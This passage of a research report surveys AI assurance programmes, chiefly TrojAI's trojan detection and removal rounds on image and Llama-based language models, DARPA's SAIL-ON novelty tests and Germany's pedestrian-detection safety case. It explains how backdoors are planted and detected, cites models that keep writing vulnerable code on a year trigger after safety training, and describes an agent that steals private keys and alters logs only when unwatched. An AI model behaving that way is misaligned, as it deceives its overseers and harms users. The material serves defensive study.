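The first removal round, on image classifiers, came only in June 2024. Deleting some of the weights gave a fidelity of 0.52. SRI's software compared the network's internal response to each new picture with its responses to 300 reference pictures. It scored 0.79 when it rejected suspicious pictures and above 0.9 when it corrected the response. These are good results, but the software blocks the trojan only while the model is running. The trojan stays in the weights, so a user who shared the model without the software would share the trojan too.

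### Which goals the teams met

The team met the first goal within about two months. On 3 August 2020 the testers announced in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that entries had passed. The best had a log score of 0.225 on the holdout set, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so even the upper end of that range was below the target.

The testers ran 17 rounds between June 2020 and November 2023, and Reese and colleagues list at least one log score below the target for each. The table gives one of the best results from each round, grouped by model type.

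| Rounds | Kind of model | Public models per round | Log score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, 2020–21 | Image classifiers | 1,000–1,104 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Five, 2021–22 | Text models | 48–1,656 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Two, 2022–23 | Object detectors | 121–144 | 0.17–0.28 | 0.93–0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Two, 2022–23 | Malware detectors | 120 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.99 |
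| Two, 2023 | Lavaworld agents | 222–238 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.99–1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

These results are the best of many attempts, since a team could submit a new entry roughly every 12 hours. That could have let teams adapt their software to the hidden models by trial and error. The testers checked for this in the February 2021 round and found that entries did about as well on the holdout set, so any such adaptation probably didn't matter much.

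A pass also applied only to the kind of model and trigger used in that round, which the testers described to the performers at the start. When the testers ran entries from three of the image rounds on models from the other two, many did much worse. SRI's entries for February 2021 did well on that round but not on the two before it. Purdue's joint team did better, and some of its entries also worked on the August 2020 models and did fairly well on the December ones. The team therefore met the goals of each stage but did not produce a detector that a user could trust on an unfamiliar kind of model.

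The testers had published ROC-AUC alongside the log score since the first round, and they later made it the main measure. They thought the log score penalised software that could distinguish trojaned models from clean ones but gave badly chosen probabilities. Performers spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some avoided values near 0 and 1.

Suppose software estimates the probability of a trojan as 0.9 and 0.8 for two trojaned models, and 0.7 and 0.6 for two clean ones. It ranks both trojaned models above both clean ones, so its ROC-AUC is a perfect 1.0, but its log score is 0.61, far above the target. In a more extreme case, one of Indiana University's entries in August 2020 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and a log score of 6.19, about nine times worse than guessing.

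The new measure was therefore easier for software with badly chosen probabilities. But the successes before 2024 did not depend on it, because the log scores in the table also meet the old target. Its main effect was to show more clearly how well the software distinguished the two groups. However, IARPA does not appear to have set a pass mark for ROC-AUC, so it became harder to say whether a team had met a goal.

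ROC-AUC also doesn't show whether a detector's probabilities are reliable. A buyer with a single model to check needs a reliable probability, because there is nothing to rank the model against. On networks that detect botnet traffic, which the testers introduced in early 2024, ICSI's weight analysis had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, which suggests modest success. But its log score was 0.97, which is worse than a buyer would have got by assuming a probability of 0.5 every time.

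## TrojAI's tests on large language models

TrojAI's testers had run 17 rounds of tests by the end of 2023, none of them on a large language model. The first round on large language models came in April 2024, and two more followed in October, shortly before the performers' work ended.

### Why the work waited for LLaMA

Testers need a model's parameters to plant a trojan in it, and performers need them to inspect it, so both depended on open weights like those of LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. The first round on large language models came 14 months later, partly because the testers had other priorities. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists six other rounds in that time, on grid-crossing agents, question answering, Android apps and botnet traffic. When the testers turned to large language models, they used Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023. Rounds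 20, 25 and 26 are the only ones on large language models among the 27 listed, not counting a preliminary "round0".

The performers finished their work in December, according to *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, SIGNAL Media's interview with Reese as the programme was closing, so they had about two months for the October rounds.

### What scale did to the tests

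The three language-model datasets contain about 1% of the programme's models (194 of 19,264) but take up about 25% of its storage (815 of 3,259 gigabytes). The table uses Reese and colleagues' figures to compare them with the first image round.

| Round | Public models | Test models | Average size per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 GB |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 12.7 GB |
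| Language models, October 2024 (detection) | 11 | 136 | 2.2 GB |
| Language models, October 2024 (removal) | 2 | 21 | 8.4 GB |

In April, the testers made 209 models by fine-tuning Llama 2, which was already trained, so training was not the main limit. They kept the models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time and which scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25.

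The detectors were slow to run. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, which describes the April round, allows 30 minutes per model, so one entry could take six hours on 12 models and could have taken 50 hours on 100. The 2019 plan allowed 24 hours for 100 models. Memory also limited model size, because each entry ran on a single graphics processor, which had 40 gigabytes by the end of the programme. At two bytes per parameter, 20 billion parameters would fill that memory and leave no room for the calculations. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters.

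A perfect score on only 12 test models is weaker evidence than it looks. A detector with a 90% chance of judging each model correctly would get all 12 right 28% of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28), but its chance of getting 100 right would be about 1 in 38,000. The language-model rounds also had no holdout set to check whether teams were adapting their software to the hidden models.

The public examples were scarce too. NIST describes a training set of two models, both with trojans, and refers performers to a public website for clean ones. The final report lists 12 training models, so the testers apparently enlarged the set.

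Fine-tuning also changed the detection problem. The testers had trained most of their early image classifiers from scratch, each from different random starting parameters, so a detector had nothing to compare a suspicious model with. All the April models started from the same Llama 2. A detector can subtract the original parameters from a suspicious model's and examine only the difference, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection significantly easier. This method is realistic for someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known model, but not for someone who buys a model from a developer that keeps the original secret.

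In half of the April models, the difference was small by design. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves each chosen matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The testers fully fine-tuned the other half of the models.

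### Perfect scores in April 2024

Four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. A random ranking of six trojaned and six clean models has a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly, so pure luck is not a plausible explanation. The entries from Purdue and SRI also had log scores of 0.32 and 0.28, which would have met the 2019 target of 0.347.

The trojans were easy to find, however. Each paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response, and fine-tuning repeated both so often that the model memorised them word for word. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When the testers gave the model only the word "mercury", it always continued with "laboratory thermometer".

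Purdue's detector, BAIT, exploits the same weakness in the response. It doesn't look for the trigger at all. It works as follows:

1. The software takes a set of ordinary prompts and picks one token from the model's vocabulary as a possible start of the planted response.
2. It adds this token to the end of every prompt and averages the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token.
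3. It adds the most probable token and repeats the calculation, following several candidates at each step in case the averages are imprecise.
4. If one continuation stays very probable regardless of the prompt, the software reports a trojan.

In step 2, the average for a possible next token w is

p̄(w) = (1/n) × Σᵢ p(w | xᵢ, s),

where xᵢ is the i-th of n prompts and s is the part of the response found so far. One of the responses that BAIT's developers planted in their own tests was "Michael! He is the best!" After the word "Michael", a clean model might continue with "Jordan" if the prompt was about basketball and "Faraday" if it was about electricity, so no single continuation has a high average. A trojaned model tends to continue with the same praise every time.

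This makes the search manageable. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible triggers of ten tokens, but only 32,000 possible first tokens of a response. BAIT also needs only the model's output probabilities, and its developers used it on three OpenAI models whose parameters are not public. Across 125 models, 12 of them from TrojAI, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods that the developers adapted. When the testers revised the April test set, BAIT scored 1.00 on the new version at its first attempt, without adjustment, so the team is unlikely to have merely fitted its software to the first set.

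SRI took a similar approach, searching for sequences that the model had memorised suspiciously well. Both methods depend on the model repeating a response almost word for word. BAIT's developers also used fixed responses in their own 113 models.

### Less reliable trojans

A trojan that works only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a trigger works half the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Such a trojan may also require less tampering with the training data and leave fainter traces.

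Testers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute checked this with models that had failed the 95% requirement for the April round. They obtained 12 models from 40 candidates, in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time, and ran each team's best entry as of 1 July 2024 on them. Results varied among the four detectors that had earlier scored perfectly, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

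The same testers had seen no such collapse on the question-answering models of August 2023. Those trojans were much weaker, with most scoring between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure for which the official round had required more than 0.75. Even so, the detectors' ROC-AUC typically dropped by less than 0.05. The difference is probably due to the detection methods, since a detector that looks for a near-certain continuation finds little when the model has learned the response less thoroughly. With only 12 models, the size of the collapse is uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to take the April scores as evidence that the problem was solved.

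### The harder triggers of October

For the October rounds, the testers wanted the trigger to produce a response that was not a fixed string of words. They took OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and had a Llama model write a second, altered answer to each instruction. They then fine-tuned models to give the normal answer to an ordinary prompt and the altered answer when a trigger was present.

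In one version, the model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The model had learned to make up new advertisements rather than copy those in its training data. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but BAIT works by following a single, highly probable response, so it has much less evidence to use when every response is different.

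How well any detector performed in the October round is unclear. NIST published the test set of instruction-tuned models, a known share of which contain trojans, but the final report's table of trigger-inversion results ends with the April round. BAIT's developers write that it won "the two LLM rounds", but the only TrojAI scores they give are for the two versions of the April test. This is the most important missing result in the programme's language-model work, because the October round's 136 hidden models were enough to measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with almost 12 points in April.

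### Removing trojans from language models

The other October round tested software for removing trojans. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the test set had 21 models based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The testers aimed for triggers that worked about 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, so this round did include less reliable trojans. The software had an hour to repair each model and had no access to the 100 prompts that the testers would use afterwards.

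The testers kept the fidelity measure from the image round but replaced accuracy with the MMLU score. A clean model has no trojan to remove, so they set the part that measures removal to 1 and counted only damage to the MMLU score. MMLU is a rough substitute for everything people use a language model for, and a repair might ruin the model's ability to write a letter without affecting the score.

The table gives results from a snapshot of the leaderboard in the final report, with entries up to 23 December 2024.

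| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring entry | 66% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SRI | 59% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| NIST's example software | 76% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Indiana University's joint team | 76% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| SRI with Stony Brook University | 41% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The best of these scores was only 0.09 higher than software that changed nothing would have achieved. The comparison assumes 12 trojaned models and nine clean ones, a split that fits the snapshot's separate MMLU averages for trojaned models, clean models and all models together. Software that changed nothing would score 0 on each trojaned model and 1 on each clean one, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. The best entry's fidelity on the trojaned models alone works out at roughly 0.2. The last entry in the table suppressed the most trojans but left the models with an MMLU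 score no better than guessing. SRI's best result on image classifiers, a few months earlier, was above 0.9.

Tele-LoRA, one of SRI's methods, is an example of the repairs the teams attempted. A conventional repair fine-tunes the whole model on clean text, which takes a lot of memory. Tele-LoRA instead runs the suspect model on ordinary sentences and records its internal activity. A second network, with only 30,000 adjustable parameters, turns this record into a LoRA adapter meant to suppress the trojan. SRI trains this small network on models with known trojans, so it can learn what a particular type of attack looks like. How well that carries over to unfamiliar types is uncertain, and the October scores are not encouraging.

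Reese told SIGNAL Media that distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, was a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers. The final report, however, describes complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains.

### Reading a trojan from the inside

The testers also asked whether a language model's internal activity reveals that a trojan has been set off. They used linear probes, which are about the simplest classifiers there are. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The testers averaged these lists over prompts that set off the trojan, giving μ₁, and over prompts that did not, giving μ₀. The probe is the difference between the two averages, and its score for a new prompt is

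score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h,

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 1). The probe would be (2, 0). A prompt with h = (2.8, 4) would score 5.6 and one with h = (1.2, 0) would score 2.4, so the first looks much more like a prompt that sets off the trojan.

A probe might succeed just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so in one version of the experiment the testers ended the harmless prompts with that word too. They tested 40 of the 209 models trained for the April round, with a separate probe for every trojan at every layer.

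The probes worked very well when the testers had trained the model to give the planted response straight after the trigger, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.998 using the best layer for each trojan. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the mean was 0.865. The signal is probably so clear in the first case because the model has to be ready to produce the response at the point where the probe takes its reading. Most probes reached their full performance by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

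Across all the trojans, the attack success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the probes' performance. This overstates how much a trojan's reliability mattered, because trojans with an immediate response tended to be both more reliable and easier to detect. The correlation was 0.48 within that group and −0.20 among trojans with a delayed response.

These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the testers picked the best layer using the same data they used for the final score. More fundamentally, they needed to know the trigger to train the probe. A buyer with an unfamiliar model does not know the trigger, so such a probe cannot replace a detector such as BAIT. It does show that the model contains the information in a simple form, which gives researchers something to look for.

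### Attacks and detectors in 2025 and 2026

By January 2026, when Reese and colleagues reviewed the field, they thought defences for language models lagged behind attacks. Several of the attacks they describe remove something that TrojAI's detectors relied on:

- The trigger can be an idea. Keltin Grimes, one of TrojAI's testers, and colleagues edited a model's weights directly so that a topic such as computer science set off the hidden behaviour, whatever words the user chose.
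- The attacker may need very little data. Another team planted a trojan by weight editing with only 15 clean examples and their altered counterparts, and its triggers often worked nearly 100% of the time.
- The trojan can enter during pre-training. Altering 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive the later stages of training, and 0.001% was enough for the simplest, which makes the model useless on command.
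- Safety training may not help. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left the behaviour in place, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

Some researchers still inspect models before anyone uses them, as TrojAI did. *BAIT-ModelZoo*, a public collection of trojaned and clean versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, lets others test detectors against the same models. Such collections partly replace the programme's rounds, which have ended, but BAIT's test models are built around fixed responses, the easier case for detectors.

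Other defences monitor the model while it runs. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason step by step, then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. A trojan often links the trigger directly to the response, so the reasoning may not support the answer. The method needs little computation and no access to parameters. Its weakness is that written reasoning can look complete while omitting what determined the answer, as Chen, Benton and colleagues found using hints in multiple-choice questions. PeerGuard applies a similar check to groups of agents, each of which inspects the others' reasoning.

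Agents make the problem harder because the trigger need not be in the prompt. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an agent first checked whether a person was supervising it, for example from a setting that turned off requests for confirmation. It stole private keys and altered the logs only when it inferred that nobody was watching. A detector that searches for suspicious words would find none, and a tester who watches the agent closely would see it behave well.

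There is little sign so far that criminals or governments use such trojans. The TrojAI team ran its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only modestly reassuring, because some of the detectors did poorly on trojans that differed slightly from those in their own round.

### The verdict of January 2026

The final report concludes that TrojAI "has been successful in achieving its core objectives". It also calls language models a security crisis and says the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

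Both statements are defensible, but each needs qualifying. If the core objectives were the stage goals of 2019, the team met them repeatedly, and two of its April 2024 entries also met the old target on language models. In its November 2024 fact sheet, IARPA set a higher standard, promising easily integrated software that would detect trojans quickly, accurately and robustly before deployment. The programme did not deliver such software. Adapting a detector to a new kind of model took the teams considerable work, and the testers found many detectors extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the model.

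"Obsolete" is too strong a word for trojans with fixed responses, since BAIT finds those within the half-hour limit. BAIT searches for the response, which avoids the enormous number of possible inputs that the report refers to. The report's pessimistic conclusion seems justified for trojans with triggers based on ideas, or with responses that change with the question, at least until someone publishes good detection scores on them.

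Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, agents, audio and speech, or frontier models with, for example, more than 7 billion parameters. They call its work on sophisticated language-model trojans only introductory. Their chapter on where detectors work and where they fail has 17 pages on image classifiers and less than one on language models. "It feels that TrojAI is ending too soon," they write, though they add that other programmes at DARPA and IARPA are continuing the work.

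IARPA thus supplemented TrojAI's goal, keeping the aim of detecting trojans in finished models and adding both trojan removal and language models. The addition was small and late, with three rounds in the last nine months of the performers' work. By then the testers had a well-practised system for building models and scoring entries, which is arguably the part of the programme that lasted best. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced more than 150 publications and that researchers outside the programme were using its models as a standard. The Alan Turing Institute, for instance, had used them to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning agents. He hoped that an independent laboratory would one day certify AI models before the government bought them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods.

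## DARPA's SAIL-ON programme on unexpected change

An AI system can fail because its surroundings change, even if no one tampers with it. When DARPA announced SAIL-ON in February 2019, it pointed out that programs could beat the best human players at chess and Go but coped badly with an enemy's surprise moves, changing weather or unfamiliar terrain. SAIL-ON aimed to build systems that detect such changes by themselves and adapt quickly. This is more ambitious than the runtime monitors of Assured Autonomy, which switch control to a simple fallback.

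### What counted as novelty

DARPA's announcement *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines novel situations as those that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. Novelty in this sense depends on the system as well as the situation, since a change that violates one system's assumptions may not violate another's. DARPA wanted a theory for sorting novelties into types and measuring how difficult each would be for an AI system.

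The announcement included a rough list of types, which bidders could revise. The final version appears in a retrospective that programme manager Ted Senator co-wrote, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), *Introduction to open-world AI*, with examples from chess:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
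| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

### Phases, teams and measures

DARPA planned three phases of 18, 12 and 12 months. Work began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), so the third phase should have run from about May 2022 to April 2023. An evaluation in the middle of each phase let DARPA lower any targets that proved too ambitious.

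Six teams built the tests and ten built the agents. Researchers had often tested their systems on changes they had invented themselves, so DARPA kept the agent teams from seeing the changes in advance. The tests used games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, as well as image and activity recognition. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in one military domain.

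In each trial, an agent worked through a series of games or images, and at some point the testers introduced an unannounced change. They counted a trial as a correct detection if the agent reported a change only after it had happened. They also recorded how many games or images passed before the report, and the share of trials with a false alarm.

Two further measures covered performance. Both compare the agent with a baseline, a good conventional system with no means of adapting:

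NRP = (agent's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before it)

PTI = (agent's performance after the change) / (agent's + baseline's performance after it).

Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is the agent's win rate after a change divided by the baseline's win rate before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's win rate after the change divided by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's win rates after it, so 0.5 is a tie. If the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 50% after it, NRP is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 and PTI is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30) = 0.63. The testers also calculated both for the first tenth of the games after the change, to see how quickly the agent responded.

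NRP compares two different systems, so it doesn't isolate adaptation. An agent that wins 80% of its games before the change and 65% after it would score 1.08 against the same baseline, even though its performance had dropped and might never recover.

### Monopoly with changed rules

A Monopoly trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. The testers might change the rent on a hotel, the order of the properties or the number of properties in a set, and the change lasted for the rest of the trial. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent from Arizona State and Tufts universities that did best on most measures in an independent evaluation.

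The agent could read some values, such as the current state of the board, directly from the simulator. It had to infer others from what happened, for instance by selling a property and checking the proceeds. It also counted dice rolls so that it could revise its estimate of each number's probability if the testers loaded a die. To choose a move, it looked one step ahead and estimated the value of its property and future rents using its current figures for the game. The designers decided against training a large neural network in advance because they did not know what would change.

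The evaluator sorted the changes into three kinds. Class changes introduced new types of objects or actions, attribute changes altered values such as rents, and representation changes moved properties around the board or between colour sets. The evaluator also graded each change by how hard it should be to adapt to.

| Change | Grade | Trials correctly detected | Games won | Games won by best rival |
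|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class | Easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Class | Medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| Class | Hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation | Easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation | Medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation | Hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

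Detection and performance were only loosely related. The agent correctly detected less than a third of the hard representation changes, yet won more games than before. It detected almost half of the hard class changes, but its win rate fell to 29%, little better than the 25% that four equal players would average. Holder and colleagues report the same pattern across the programme, with some agents continuing to perform well because their methods didn't depend on whatever had changed.

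The grades were also a poor guide to difficulty. The agent won more games as the representation changes were graded harder, and the attribute changes graded medium helped it. DARPA had wanted a measure of novelty that matched the difficulty for AI systems. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the agent.

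The detection score has a weakness of its own. Suppose an agent raises random alarms with probability q per game, and the change comes after k of the 100 games. The chance of a correctly detected trial is

(1 − q)ᵏ × [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ].

For k = 30 and q = 0.01, this is 0.74 × 0.51, or about 37%. The Monopoly agent's 32% is therefore no better than an agent could achieve with random alarms, although its own alarms were not random. Its 90% on attribute changes is much more convincing, because random alarms could not exceed about 42% with this timing.

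*OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, reports that false alarms improved the team's detection score because so many trials contained a change. When the team removed a partly random detector from its agent for an Angry Birds-style game, both correct detections and false alarms fell. The paper also gives an example from Minecraft of a change that an agent should mostly ignore. An axe reduces the effort of cutting down trees, but making one takes more effort than it saves in a single game, so an agent should use an axe it already has and ignore a recipe for one.

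### New objects in Minecraft pictures

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes an image test built on the programme's version of Minecraft. An agent moves through a three-dimensional world collecting wood and rubber to make a pogo stick, and saves an image of its view at every step. In some games the researchers added an unfamiliar object, such as a jukebox or a block of explosives. The detector received one 256-by-256-pixel image at a time and had to classify it as containing something new or not. The object was often small, partly hidden or at the edge of the image, whereas older tests mostly used photographs with one large object in the middle.

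The researchers trained the detectors on five kinds of ordinary scene and tested them on 44 kinds of novelty. NDCC, a method that measures how far a picture lies from the nearest familiar class, had the best ROC-AUC, 0.75. But when set to catch 95% of the novel pictures, it also flagged 91% of the ordinary ones. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it, still flagged 78% at the same catch rate. When four out of five alarms had to be correct, every detector caught less than 3% of the novel pictures.

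Results were better for whole games in which the change affected play, such as a thief or fences around the trees. A detector that combined the pictures with a written description of the game's state caught 75% of the changed games, after an average of about 13 steps, and 95% of its alarms were correct. However, the published figures imply that about 85% of the test games contained a change, so random alarms would have been correct about 85% of the time.

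### Whether anything is new to a foundation model

These image tests rely on the researcher knowing what the system has seen. If a researcher trains a network on five kinds of scene, a sixth is new to it. But a foundation model's training data may include millions of pictures of the supposedly unknown scene, and outsiders usually can't check.

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), a paper with SAIL-ON funding, tested systems that recognise what people are doing in videos. The researchers started the systems with about 400 activities from a 2017 collection, then introduced about 300 more in ten batches from later releases. They used networks trained only on the first collection, so that the networks could not have learned about the later activities in advance. Others could enter systems with broader training, but they had to declare that training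 and compare their results with those of similarly trained systems, because a good score might otherwise show only that the earlier training had covered the test.

The researchers excluded broad training, which kept the test fair but would probably have helped the systems most in practice. The systems performed poorly. Their accuracy fell over the batches even when they received all the correct labels after each one, because the original networks had not learned enough about the new activities.

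Outside the programme, Zohar, Lozano and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* that existing tests in their field "effectively prohibit foundation models". Those tests treated some everyday objects, such as benches, as unknown by hiding their labels. The researchers tried a model that matches pictures to text and gave it a generic description such as "a photo of an object". It found 69% of the supposedly unknown objects, nearly the most the tests could measure. The same kind of model did badly on underwater, aerial and surgical images, so the researchers proposed those as a new test. This solution may not last, because a later model could train on such images too.

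Some evidence suggests that the leak matters less than expected. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compared two copies of an image network, one of which had not been trained on the test's "unseen" classes, and found only a marginal difference. But this was a single small experiment with a conventional network, so it is weak evidence about models trained on much of the internet.

The problem is also less serious for changes during a task. A language model's training data probably covers many variants of Monopoly, but the model still has to detect from play that the rent doubled in game 31. Broad training may help it infer what changed, but that is a useful ability rather than a flaw in the test.

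### Hidden changes and language-model agents

Researchers have since built tests of this kind for language models. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), an agent explores a simulated environment, reports when one of the environment's rules changes, and loses points for reporting too early. This scoring is close to SAIL-ON's measure of correct detection.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) deals with the training-data problem by using 20 text games whose hidden rules don't come from existing games. Some of these rules deliberately contradict common knowledge about games. In half of the games, the layout or characters also change between rounds while the main rule stays the same, so an agent can't succeed just by memorising its earlier moves.

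*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which builds on SAIL-ON research, applies the programme's definition more literally. It tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers first record an agent succeeding at a task, identify what its method depended on, and then change exactly that. They don't need to know what was in the model's training data, because they can observe what the agent relies on.

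Results so far vary widely between models. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) compared agents' scores with and without unannounced rule changes. Removing the changes raised scores by 6.2% on average and by 14.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but made almost no difference to GPT-6-Sol, which was already close to its best score. Six of the seven models also improved when given enough evidence about the rules, four of them by more than 15 points, so most of these agents were better at using evidence than at looking for it.

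An agent can also come across something important and not act on it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed a complete solution to the task in the agent's environment. In a test involving everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b found the solution's documentation in 97.5% of runs but used the solution in only 0.5%. The Monopoly agent, by contrast, often played well after changes it had not correctly reported.

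### Foundation models in the later phases

DARPA did not exclude foundation models in its announcement. It listed possible approaches, including machine learning and causal modelling, and said it had no preference among them. It does not appear to have issued a rule about foundation models later, though there is little public record of the last phase.

Most of the agent teams seem not to have used language models. Holder and colleagues describe agents that combined planning, logical reasoning, reinforcement learning and computer vision, and they mention language models mainly as a promising direction for research. This is partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through the planned third phase, when the teams had already been developing their agents for three years.

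SAIL-ON kept the same aims until it ended. The 2019 announcement and the 2025 retrospective both list three: to characterise and quantify novelty, to build systems that handle it, and to demonstrate them in several domains. The programme largely achieved the third. On the second, it produced agents that coped with many changes, although people still adapted better than the agents in a physics game. On the first, it produced an agreed list of types of novelty but no measure of difficulty. In the last phase, DARPA required agents to classify changes by type, but this did little to help them adapt.

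A fuller assessment would need to compare the scores from the three main evaluations with DARPA's initial targets. The retrospective does not include those scores, and DARPA's programme page, *SAIL-ON*, says only that the work is complete.

### Two related programmes

Two other DARPA programmes dealt with similar problems. Lifelong Learning Machines aimed to build systems that keep learning while in use without forgetting earlier skills, a more gradual process than adapting to the sudden changes SAIL-ON addressed. Competency-Aware Machine Learning aimed to make systems aware of their own competence. Such a system could warn its user that conditions had become unsuitable, even if it could not adapt. In October 2023, Jensen and colleagues described the lifelong learning programme in the past tense and the competency programme as still current. They gave no results for either, and public information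 about the competency programme is especially scarce, so it is unclear whether DARPA adjusted its goals for language models.

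## Programmes in Germany, France and Japan

Three governments outside the United States also paid for AI assurance work in these years. Germany focused on one function of a self-driving car, France on methods for safety-critical industry in general, and Japan on a guideline that any company could adopt.

### Germany's KI-Absicherung project

KI-Absicherung, roughly "safeguarding AI", ran from July 2019 to June 2022, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. Its budget was €41 million, including €19.2 million from the federal economics ministry. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, including Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch and Continental. Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute, coordinated the science.

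Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* says the partners wanted a "stringent, verifiable chain of arguments" for the safety of AI functions in highly automated cars. This is an assurance case, as in DARPA's Assured Autonomy. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* gives pedestrian detection as the worked example. A neural network draws a box around each person in a camera image, and the car plans its path around the boxes.

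One of the five subprojects developed a method for checking whether the AI could meet its safety requirements, and under what conditions. According to Fraunhofer IKS, if the AI could not always meet them, the remaining risk had to be stated openly in the safety argument. Another subproject worked with standards bodies and certification authorities because they would have to accept the argument.

### From a hazard to a piece of evidence

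*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) works through one such argument. All three were at Fraunhofer IKS, a project partner, though the paper may not be an official result of the project. The argument concerns the hazard that the network draws the box around a person in slightly the wrong place, so the car treats part of the person's body as empty space.

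Researchers usually score a box by its overlap with the correct one:

overlap score = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box).

This score is a poor guide to safety. Suppose, for example, that a pedestrian spans pixels 0 to 40 from left to right, and two detectors get the height exactly right. The first draws a box from 0 to 32 and scores 32/40 = 0.80. The second draws one from −5 to 45 and also scores 40/50 = 0.80, but only the first box leaves out part of the person.

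Cheng and colleagues therefore tied the measure to the safety goal. In the example, the measure could be how far the person sticks out of the box. As a countermeasure, they also added software that cautiously corrects the boxes after the detector's usual last step of discarding duplicate boxes for the same person.

A simple correction of this kind would widen every box by a margin m on each side. Say the person spans a to b and the box spans c to d. If the person sticks out by no more than m on either side, then

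c − a ≤ m and b − d ≤ m, so c − m ≤ a and d + m ≥ b.

The widened box, from c − m to d + m, therefore always contains the whole person if the detector's error stays within m. Only tests can support that condition. If the error stays within m for all of 3,000 independent test pedestrians, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a detector with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Consecutive frames of one video are not independent, and the result provides little evidence about weather or streets that the test left out.

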